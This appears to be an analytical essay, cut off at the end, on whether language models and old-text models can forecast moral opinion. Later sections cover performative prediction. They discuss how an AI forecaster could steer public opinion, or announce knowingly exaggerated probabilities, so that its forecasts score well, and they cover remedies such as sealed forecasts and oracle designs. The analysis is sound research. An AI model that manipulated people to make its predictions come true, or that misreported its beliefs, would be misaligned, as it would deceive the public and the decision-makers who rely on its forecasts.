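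In *Obesity in 2020*, published in 2011, Swierstra and Keulartz imagined three futures for western Europe that can now be compared with what happened. In the first, society holds individuals responsible for their weight, and in the second, it holds companies responsible. In the third, a drug makes the question of responsibility less important. The first two both include official Dutch advice in 2012 that everyone should have regular genetic tests, which never came. The second also includes large health warnings on chocolate bars. Chile had introduced something similar by 2016, but western Europe had not. The drug in the third scenario came too early, since Wegovy was not yet on sale in 2020.

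In 2020 people still disagreed about whether to blame individuals, their surroundings or their biology, much as they had in 2011. A forecast of no change would therefore probably have been more accurate than all three scenarios. The test is slightly unfair, because Swierstra and Keulartz wrote that their scenarios "do not pretend to foretell the future", and they gave no probabilities. Researchers could also score the scenario about screening for genetic susceptibility to common diseases in Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink's *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*.

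A better test would collect forecasts in advance. Researchers could choose 30 little-known technologies by a fixed rule, such as taking every one that a government technology office mentioned in a given year. Some ethicists would write technomoral scenarios for them, and others would rely on their own judgment. Both groups would list the arguments they expected to be the ten most common in newspapers and parliament in ten years' time, and estimate the probability that most people would accept each technology by then. Ten years later, readers who had not seen the forecasts would record which arguments people had made.

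The lists of arguments would need to be compared with a generic list, which could do very well. If eight of the ten arguments on an ethicist's list turn up in the real debate, but so do seven of ten copied straight from Swierstra and Rip's catalogue, the ethicist's scenario has added very little. The forecasts of acceptance would need to beat the no-change benchmark, which experts in other forecasting contests have often failed to do.

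The number of technologies also matters. Someone guessing at random whether support would rise or fall would have only about a 5% chance of getting at least 20 of 30 technologies right, but a 17% chance of getting at least seven of ten right. Researchers would have to start with more than 30, since the public may never debate some of them.

Even if ethicists could foresee only the arguments and not the verdict, they would still be useful to other forecasters, because their lists of likely arguments might improve surveys of argument advantage for unfamiliar options. To test this, researchers could describe a new option to two groups, show an ethicist's list to only one, and measure the argument advantage in both. If the scores from the group that saw the list were closer to those measured after a real public debate, the list would have improved the forecast of which side was likely to gain.

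## Language models as forecasters of moral opinion

Surveys about unfamiliar options are slow and expensive, and nobody can yet survey the people of 2056. A language model can answer thousands of questions in an hour, and its training text includes many moral arguments. Some researchers therefore hope to use language models in place of survey respondents. If that worked well enough, a model might also forecast how opinion will change.

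Three tasks are easy to confuse here:

- *Reproducing known opinion.* The model gives the results of a survey that people have already taken.
- *Estimating present opinion on a new question.* The model predicts what people would say today about something no pollster has asked.
- *Forecasting opinion after years of debate.* The model predicts what people will say once they have heard the arguments and lived with the option.

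A language model may reproduce the results of past opinion surveys simply because it has read them. To estimate opinion on a new question, it has to generalise from people's present values. To predict society's eventual verdict, it also has to forecast how debate and events will change those values over decades. A model could be very good at the first two tasks and useless at the third, and nearly all the evidence is about the first.

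### How a model answers for a population

The most common method is to describe a respondent in the prompt, such as a 60-year-old Catholic nurse who votes Labour, and ask the model to answer as that person would. Researchers repeat this with many descriptions and count the answers. Hashemi and colleagues used simulated respondents like these to repeat the Music Lab experiment. Another method is to train the model further on real survey data until it predicts people's answers well. The simplest method is to ask the model directly what percentage of a population would choose each answer.

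The first studies appeared in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave the model GPT-3 descriptions of Americans and found that its answers matched the pattern of opinion in a national election survey. Later studies, described in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found faults in models' answers. Models' opinions were closest to those of young, liberal people in rich Western countries (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), and simulated answers varied too little (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024). The models in those studies are now obsolete, but newer ones have some of the same faults.

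### What the studies of 2026 found

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two of these methods. They took 84 questions on political issues from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play a member of the group 20 times, and also asked it once for the group's whole distribution of answers.

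The direct question worked better. Its answers were closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and its error in the average answer was smaller by about a tenth of the scale. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emulate or Estimate?* that the better method depends on the kind of model. Developers usually turn a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, into a *post-trained model* by training it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The researchers tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The table shows the error for two of the pairs and for a leading commercial model. An error of 0.2 means that 20% of the answers would have to move to a different option to match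 the real survey.

| Model | Error when asked for the distribution | Error when playing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | Not tested |

Assuming that people split equally among the four answers gives an error of 0.271. Base models playing respondents were hardly better than an equal split on this measure, although they did clearly better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. Post-trained models playing respondents were much worse than an equal split. They also predicted differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans that were roughly twice as large as the real ones.

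Ku and colleagues set a harder task, predicting individual people's answers. They used a single survey of 1,206 Taiwanese, conducted after the 2024 elections. They gave each model a respondent's answers to 28 questions and asked it to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model was exactly right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a standard statistical method trained on about 960 other respondents.

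Accuracy varied widely by subject. On average, the models correctly predicted people's answers 67% of the time on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% of the time on where they stood between independence and unification with China. The China question had 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the statistical method was still right 56% of the time. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on Taiwan's most sensitive issue. If so, moral controversies may be among the subjects on which simulated respondents are least accurate.

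In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) checked whether language models' simulated survey answers have the same statistical structure as human ones. They tested 61 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work and change, using the profiles of 100 of the employees. The best language model scored 0.813 out of 1 for overall resemblance to the human data. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.824.

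Fourteen of the models return a probability for each possible answer instead of text. All 14 predicted a particular person's answers less accurately than the overall frequencies of answers among other employees did. Part of the difficulty was that a person's background was little help in predicting their answers. Even a regression fitted to real employees improved on those frequencies by only 1%. Background was similarly little help in predicting how people would turn out in the Fragile Families Challenge.

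Simulated people's opinions are also too strongly correlated with one another. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that opinions on unrelated issues were between 1.6 and 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated Americans as among real ones. The most recent model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme. Respondents' party explained more than seven times as much of the variation in that model's answers as in real people's answers.

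Macy and colleagues found that chance could determine which party took up an unfamiliar issue. A simulated public that follows party lines closely would probably split clearly by party on a new issue before real parties had taken sides.

Newer models are not reliably better at simulating survey respondents. In 5 of the 10 product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one. Asking models directly for an estimate of opinion looks more promising, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that larger models usually made smaller errors and the commercial model made the smallest. A forecaster of moral verdicts needs to know the level of support in a whole society, and a direct estimate also comes closer to providing that.

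### Whether anyone has tested new questions

None of these studies shows that a model can estimate opinion on a question absent from its training data. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, seven months before the model's training data ended. They think it unlikely that the model had seen the results for each group, but they can't rule it out. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a survey from 2019 and models whose training data ran to 2024 or 2025. The Lithuanian answers are openly available. In the Taiwanese study, "unseen" means that the prompt left out the person's own answer, but it did include the population's overall distributions of answers.

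A few other studies come closer to the second task. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe one where Kim and Lee trained a model on the General Social Survey. The model filled in individuals' missing answers well but was less accurate on questions that had never been on the survey. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) also tests models on filling in missing answers, using surveys conducted at different times relative to the models' training, including one after Germany's 2025 election.

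*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examines how well models predicted opinion that was changing while they answered. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, researchers had asked several models almost daily to predict how voters would rate the candidates. All nine models in the comparison overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and internet access did not reliably help. These are old models, and the researchers asked simple questions and did not try to elicit the models' best predictions. But the errors were nearly all in the same direction, so averaging several models would not have removed them.

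Researchers could properly test models on the second task at little cost. They could write questions about several dozen unfamiliar practices, record the models' estimates, and only then survey the public, so that the results could not be in the models' training data. The third task is much harder to test this way because researchers would have to wait decades for the results.

### Comparisons with human forecasters

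Parikh and colleagues describe an AI system by Halawi and colleagues that searches for relevant news and combines several forecasts of an event. Its accuracy approached that of human forecasters and sometimes exceeded it. But other researchers found that language models did not consistently beat simple statistical methods at predicting how a series of numbers would continue.

The closest comparison to moral debate comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message and researchers measure how much it changes their answers. According to Ku and colleagues, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.91. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that models have predicted such effects about as well as human forecasters.

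This is encouraging, because moral debate consists partly of people hearing arguments and sometimes changing their minds. But the experiments measured immediate reactions to messages that researchers had chosen, and anyone forecasting a moral verdict would also have to predict which arguments people will hear over several decades. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so these results are a poor guide to how AI would compare with experts today. None of these comparisons tested forecasts of moral opinion years ahead. The social scientists in Grossmann's tournaments did forecast attitudes, but only one year ahead.

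### ProgressGym

Researchers can test forecasts of moral opinion without waiting for the future by starting from a past period. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests from text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they took two sizes of the modern language model Llama 3 and trained them further on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period. They put thousands of moral questions to each model and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, such as how likely it was to choose one moral rule over others in a dilemma.

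In the PG-Predict task, an AI system moves forward one century at a time and learns what the stand-in for each century prefers. After each step, the researchers compare the system's 19 numbers with those of the present and later centuries, giving more weight to later centuries. A system therefore scores well if its values resemble those that people later held.

Qiu and colleagues tested systems that only kept up with each century's values and others that projected past changes forward. A system that only kept up, which is similar to forecasting no change, scored highest at 31.7. The best projecting system scored 31.3. With a different training technique, projecting did better than keeping up (29.5 against 23.3), but both scores were lower. The researchers call these results exploratory.

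ProgressGym has a more basic problem as a test of foresight. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, including accounts of how past moral disputes ended, and further training on Victorian books would not erase what it had learned. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their 18 stand-in models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. A system that did well on PG-Predict would therefore have shown that it could follow trends among these models, which may differ from the trends among people.

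### Models that have read only old text

Since then, several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of these, Talkie. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and its training text is English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. In principle, such a model could make a forecast about 1978 that researchers can check at once.

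To see how Talkie handles later events, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a New York Times feature. They measured how improbable each description was according to the model's probabilities, which they call its surprisingness. Surprisingness was higher for events after 1930, rose especially sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

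This is some evidence that Talkie's knowledge thins out after 1930, but it is a weak test of forecasting. A description may get a low probability because nobody could have expected the event, or only because it contains new words. Talkie would give a low probability to a sentence about a transistor even if the event it described were entirely predictable.

Some later text also got into the training data. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list laws from his New Deal, and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a library misdates a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one.

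In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage. They asked Talkie and other old-text models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some further information. The version of Talkie trained for conversation answered correctly for 34.5% of events up to its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 later ones. Without the year requirement, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%, or about nine later events.

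Even this little leakage could matter a great deal for moral forecasts. Luo and colleagues' model, which was meant to contain no information from after 1913, gave an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to a periodical that began before 1913 and whose later volumes the library had filed under the year of the first. A model trained on a few such volumes might correctly predict wider racial equality without any foresight. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values are harder to detect than later facts, because values don't come with dates.

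Modern values can also enter when developers train a model to converse. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, but then used a modern model, Claude, to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They accept that this inevitably gives Talkie some modern habits. The base model, which lacks this training, would be safer for a test of moral foresight.

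It is also unclear how well Talkie represents its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions whose answers come from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Talkie did best among the openly available models when scored on the probability it assigned to the real historical answers. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with modern commercial models, and none was fully convincing. Even a perfect model of old text would overrepresent people who wrote for publication.

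Researchers have already used Talkie in an experiment about morality, though not for forecasting. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a current model and then guess whether that model would judge various situations good or bad. Those who had used Talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. The experiment shows an effect on people today but, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

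### A test using in vitro fertilisation

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on old text could have predicted how people would receive a later technology. IVF would be a good place to start, because scientists had not achieved it by 1930 and American polls on it run from 1978 to 2024. A correct prediction about one technology would prove little, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Researchers could instead test the model on nine options from the earlier comparison of polls on reproduction and cloning. In the last poll on each, the public accepted three (IVF, donating spare embryos and unpaid surrogacy) and rejected six, including paid surrogacy, choosing a child's sex and cloning humans.

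The test could run like this:

1. Historians describe each option in words that were in use before 1931. For IVF, they might write that a physician takes an egg from a wife who cannot conceive, unites it with her husband's seed in a glass dish and returns it to her womb. Other historians check that the descriptions contain no hint of the outcome.
2. Researchers write the opening of an imaginary newspaper article, dated to the year of the last poll, which describes the option and begins to report what the public thinks of it. They write two endings, one saying that most people approve and the other that most disapprove.
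3. They calculate how probable the base model finds each ending, and repeat this with many different wordings. This avoids asking for percentages, which would make little sense to a model whose text predates modern opinion polls. It also relies on what Talkie did best in the tests by Underwood and colleagues.
4. They rank the nine options by the probability of approval and compare the ranking with the polls.

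The ranking matters because old text may be generally disapproving. A model that always predicted rejection would be right about six of the nine options without distinguishing between them. A random ranking would have only a 1 in 84 chance of putting all three accepted options above all six rejected ones. If the researchers also scored the probabilities, the model would have to beat a Brier score of 0.22, the result of giving every option a one-in-three chance.

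To check for leakage, the researchers could ask the model about relevant facts from after its cutoff, such as the contraceptive pill or the birth of Louise Brown. They could also repeat the test with models that have different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models limited to Polish text from before 1918, mentions a family called Ranke-4B with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The training text of the later models could include *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about babies grown in bottles, and the first reports of animal eggs fertilised in the laboratory. If approval of IVF were less probable under those models, the drop would show how much those early fears affected the forecast.

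The nine options are closely related, so a model could rank them well with one simple rule, such as that people accept whatever helps a married couple have a child. If the model learned that rule from text written before 1931, its success would still show that values visible then were a good guide to opinion decades later. It would not show that those values fixed the outcome, because the polls record only one history. Running the model a thousand times would measure the model's uncertainty, not how often the twentieth century would have turned out differently.

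A failure would be harder to interpret. Talkie is small by current standards, and when Luo and colleagues asked it about events before its own cutoff, it correctly described and dated only about a third of them. It might therefore fail at a forecast that a well-read person in 1930 could have made. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Repeating the test with increasingly large models would show whether the forecasts improve, if the researchers check each model for leaks.

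## When the forecast changes the verdict

A forecast about an undecided moral question can affect the outcome. If a trusted forecaster announced that most people would come to accept embryo editing, some doubters might stop objecting and some opponents might start to organise. *Reflexivity* is this effect of a forecast, or of acting on it, on the outcome. If a model trained on old text forecast the reception of IVF today, it could not have this effect, because pollsters have already recorded that reception.

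The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reflexivity made it impossible to forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, report that he saw the same problem in all predictions about society.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

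In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Let p be the level of support the forecaster announces and R(p) the actual support that follows. The forecast is consistent, meaning it comes true once published, if R(p) = p.

Suppose support would be 50% if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of p changes it to R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecaster who announces 50% raises support to 55% and is wrong. A forecaster who announces 60% is right, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, but has raised support by ten points.

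A consistent forecast always exists if R is continuous, that is, if a tiny change in the announced figure never causes a jump in actual support. Actual support can't be below 0% when the forecaster announces 0%, or above 100% when the forecaster announces 100%. So as the announced figure rises from 0% to 100%, actual support starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal at some point.

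Without continuity, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose 70% of people approve of a practice when they hear that less than half do, and 30% approve otherwise. Announcing 30% would produce 70% approval, and announcing 70% would produce 30%, so a forecaster who kept publishing the latest result would alternate between the two forever.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine someone who always does the opposite of any forecast they see. Even in a fully deterministic world, no amount of knowledge or computing power can produce a correct forecast to show this person. But an observer outside that world could predict both the failed forecast and what the person does next. A verdict can therefore be fully determined even if nobody can correctly announce it in advance.

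*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a partial solution, which is to choose the forecast at random. In the example, a forecaster could announce 49% or 51% with equal probability. The forecasts and the results would then both average 50%, although each forecast would be wrong by 21 points. Being right only on average might be acceptable for thousands of loan applications, but it is little use for a verdict that a society reaches once.

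If people react the opposite way, so that 30% approve when they hear a forecast that less than half will, and 70% approve otherwise, then forecasts of 30% and 70% would both come true. The forecaster in effect chooses the verdict by choosing which of the two to announce.

This case is probably more realistic for moral opinion than the one with no consistent forecast. A jump rules out a consistent forecast only if announcing a majority reduces support, but in the experiments with separate groups, an early majority usually attracted support. However, *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether leaders in elections usually gain or lose support. Institutions can also cause jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common when decision-makers act only if a prediction passes a threshold.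 For example, if donors funded a campaign against a practice only once forecast approval passed 50%, announcing a majority could reduce support for the practice.

Even when a consistent forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. In the first example, the consistent forecast would fall from 60% to about 53% if half the public ignored it and stayed at 50% support. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

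### Stable forecasts and good outcomes

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two properties of a forecasting model. A model is *performatively stable* if, once people have reacted to it, no other model would fit the resulting data better. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would achieve a better score when each model is scored on the data that results from people's reactions to it.

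The table adapts their biased-coin example to moral verdicts. It assumes that announcing a probability p of acceptance makes the true probability 0.45 + 0.3p.

| Announced probability | True probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.250 |

The honest forecast, 64.3%, is stable, but a forecaster who wants the best score will announce 75%, knowing it is too high. The exaggeration makes the forecast somewhat less accurate but also moves the true probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post about AI systems that answer questions, describes the same incentive.

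In a more extreme example from Perdomo, announcing any probability up to 50% makes the true probability one point higher than announced, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. A forecaster who randomly announces figures very close to 50% can pass demanding calibration tests, but scores about 0.25, no better than always guessing 50%. A forecaster who announces 0% or 100% scores a much better 0.01, because the announcement makes the matching outcome 99% likely.

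"Optimal" here means only the best score on whatever measure the designer chose, such as accuracy, profit or public approval. A model could do very well on any of these while society reached a bad verdict. A stable model need not score well even on the chosen measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the largest error. Yet according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), many methods look for stable models because they are easier to find and check.

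Officials may also act on a forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that the most accurate forecast is generally biased when the forecaster is unsure how strongly a decision-maker will react to it. Such a forecast of public approval would mislead a regulator who took it at face value.

### An AI that also creates the options

An AI system could do much more to change the verdict than publish a forecast. Suppose it forecasts approval of a fertility treatment and also designs the treatment, chooses when to introduce it and writes the announcement. With a neutral launch, 45% of people would approve after ten years, but approval would range from 30% to 65% across the launches available to the AI. The AI could therefore forecast either 30% or 65% and make the forecast correct by choosing the launch that produces that result.

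The AI's success would be good evidence that it understands how people react, but not that their present values favoured the treatment. If it can reliably produce a majority for or against the treatment from the same values, those values did not determine the verdict before the AI chose. The details of an option can matter a great deal. For example, Americans were more willing to let a public agency pay kidney donors than to let patients pay them, so an AI could make approval more likely by proposing public payment.

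Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of succeeding *learning* and *steering*. A forecaster learns when it fits its predictions to people as they are, and steers when it changes people to fit its predictions. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might mistake a steering forecaster for one that had no influence and was just very good at predicting.

*Performative power* measures how much a firm can steer people. It is the largest average change in their data, here their approval, that the firm could cause by acting differently. In the fertility example it is at least 20 points, the difference between the neutral launch and the most popular one. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and personalised predictions increase a firm's power. Two competing firms with identical services have none, because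 users can leave. Competition might restrain AI forecasters less, since people don't choose which forecasts their neighbours hear, and several companies' models could favour the same option.

There is already some evidence that AI systems influence opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The posts these people wrote leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

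People and AI systems can also influence each other. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained AI systems on people's slightly biased judgments. The systems amplified the bias, and people who then interacted with them became more biased themselves. Neither study followed a moral debate over years. But if developers train a model on opinions that earlier models shaped, both its forecasts and surveys of present values will partly reflect those earlier models' influence.

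### Sealed and unused forecasts

One remedy is to have someone other than the forecaster keep the forecast sealed until society has reached its verdict, then publish it. Rummens and Cuypers discuss the ideal version, which the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", where information reaches the predictor but none gets out. They argue that no physical predictor can be completely isolated in this way, but that near-isolation is often enough, as when someone calculates Jupiter's orbit without noticeably affecting Jupiter.

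A sealed forecast can't help anyone make a decision, which is a serious drawback if the verdict takes thirty years. Sealing also fails if the AI acts on the forecast, so a different system, without access to the forecast, would have to design and present the options. And sealing achieves little if the public can ask the same model the same question. In a version of the paradox by the philosopher Michael Scriven, people defy a forecast they haven't been shown, because they can work it out themselves.

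Another remedy is to publish most forecasts but score only those that nobody used. Armstrong and O'Rorke made a similar proposal for question-answering AI in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The system earns a reward only when a random event prevents anyone from reading its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing people. For moral forecasts, researchers could seal 20 out of 100 at random and score only those. The selection needs to be random because officials might otherwise ignore the forecasts they found implausible, and those could be unusually inaccurate.

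This makes the evidence much weaker. If the AI correctly forecast the direction of opinion in 14 of the 20 sealed cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 46% to 88%, so it might be no better than a coin flip. The score also measures only how well the AI predicts when nobody hears the forecast. Comparing the sealed cases with the published ones would help show how much the forecasts changed opinion, provided publishing one forecast did not affect debate about the other options.

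Scoring published forecasts for accuracy penalises useful warnings, because a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out of high school. If the system works as intended, schools help those pupils and some of the predictions turn out to be false. Likewise, a forecast that people will reject a treatment as unsafe might lead its designers to make it safer, and people might then accept it.

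Researchers have also tried to remove the incentive to steer without hiding anything. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a training change that leads an AI towards consistent forecasts by adjusting each forecast for accuracy while treating the world's reaction as given. This would discourage the exaggeration in the table, but when two forecasts are both consistent, something still has to determine which one the AI gives.

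*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines another approach, in which the forecaster predicts the outcome under each of several conditions. An AI could report that approval would reach 65% after one launch and 30% after another. People would then know that the choice of launch affected approval, and someone other than the AI could make that choice. But only the forecast for the chosen launch could be checked directly.

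### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper had a different reason for thinking long-range forecasts of history impossible. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future discoveries. A society therefore can't predict what it will know later, or how that knowledge will change its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that he accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". He thought unconditional long-term predictions were possible only for isolated, repetitive systems such as the solar system.

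Popper's conclusion is too broad for moral verdicts, since an unpredictable discovery may leave the verdict unchanged. For example, supporters of cremation lost one of their main arguments when doctors stopped believing that bad air from corpses spread disease, but the British came to accept cremation anyway.

An AI might produce today the arguments that people would otherwise think of in thirty years. Popper's premise that a predictor can't foresee its own discoveries doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't apply to the discoveries of slower thinkers. A teacher who knows a proof can predict that a good student will eventually find it. Once the AI has produced an argument, the argument is part of what it knows now, even if the public won't discover it until later.

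The AI still could not predict every change in a moral debate by reasoning, because some of the knowledge that changes these debates comes from experiments and experience. Surgeons in 1968 could not have worked out by reasoning alone that cyclosporine would stop patients' bodies from rejecting new hearts. Popper's premise also applies again if later AI systems join the debate, because the AI would have to predict the discoveries of systems at least as capable as itself. And a list of future arguments would not include who will make them, when, or how many people they will persuade.

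Researchers could test part of this ability with models trained only on old text. They could ask such a model for arguments about IVF, then compare its list with the arguments people made in 1978. If no later text had leaked into the training data, a good match would show that the arguments could have been predicted from text written decades earlier.

An AI with this ability would also have to keep the arguments to itself while it made its forecast. If it published them all at once, people would hear in a month what they might otherwise have heard over thirty years, and in a different order. They might reach the same verdict sooner, or reach a different one.

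## Whether there is a fact about what people would have concluded

*Idealised deliberation* is an imagined process in which people judge with full information, ample time and fair discussion. Anyone can check a forecast of a real verdict by waiting, but if an AI acts on what people would decide through idealised deliberation, no later event will show whether it was right, because the deliberation never takes place. There may not even be a fact about what people would have decided.

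Congress banned payment for kidneys in 1984, and Americans have never held a long, well-informed national debate about it. If an AI reported that they would have approved of payment after such a debate, what would make the report true?

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known proposal of this kind. It suggests that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B.

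Some Americans may resemble Fred, since for some people in the survey by Elias and colleagues, support for payment depended on the number of extra transplants. If these people learned the true number, that might settle the question for them. Other people would need to change in ways that are harder to predict, and Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise:

- *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes could go several ways.
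- *Muddle* means that the wishes conflict. Someone might object to payment if it were legal and to the kidney shortage if it were not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person today. At a long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, similarly limits the AI to what most people would predictably want. These safeguards are sensible, but they work only if the AI can tell open questions from settled ones.

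### When "they would have approved" is true

Philosophers call claims about what would have happened *counterfactuals*. In the standard accounts, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is about the possible worlds most similar to ours where its condition holds. Here, the condition is that Americans hold the debate.

Kit Fine objected in 1975 to judging counterfactuals by how similar other worlds are to ours. He pointed out that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where the button failed would look much more like ours. Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals. The most important are avoiding large violations of natural law and matching our history exactly for as long as possible. Rough resemblance counts for little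 or nothing. So the fact that a world with the ban on payment looks more like ours doesn't show that Americans would have kept the ban.

Suppose the debate could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, none of them closer to our world than the rest, and Americans approve of payment in 600. Stalnaker holds that either they would have approved or they would not have. But he counts a claim as true only if it holds whichever of the closest worlds we pick, so neither alternative is determinately true. Lewis takes "they would have approved" to mean that they approve in all the closest worlds, so he counts it as false, along with "they would not have approved". In a passage that Hannikainen quotes, Lewis accepts the same result for the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. He denies both that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots and that Bizet would not have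 been Italian.

Ordinary speech seems to favour Stalnaker, since people hear "I doubt that they would have approved" as "I believe that they would not have approved". Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, think this is weak evidence. "I don't think you should leave" usually suggests that you should stay, but nobody concludes that leaving is always either required or forbidden.

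They also imagine 100 identical coins that nobody ever flips. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, it is hard to see what could make it true that the first would have landed heads and the second tails. The same puzzle arises for two identical countries that never debated paying for kidneys. Stalnaker can answer that the facts are indeterminate, but Todd and colleagues argue that he must then reject some seemingly harmless classical logic.

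If someone asks an AI whether Americans would have approved of payment, the correct answer on Lewis's account is "no", even though approval was the likelier result. But most people will take that "no" to mean that Americans would have rejected payment.

Hájek sets a stricter standard in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air in an office will end up outside it. He argues that the claim "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is therefore false, because I might not. The table shows what each philosopher would say about "they would have approved".

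| | Approval in all 1,000 cases | Approval in all but one freak case | Approval in 600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | True | True if the freak case is too unlike our world to count, otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate |
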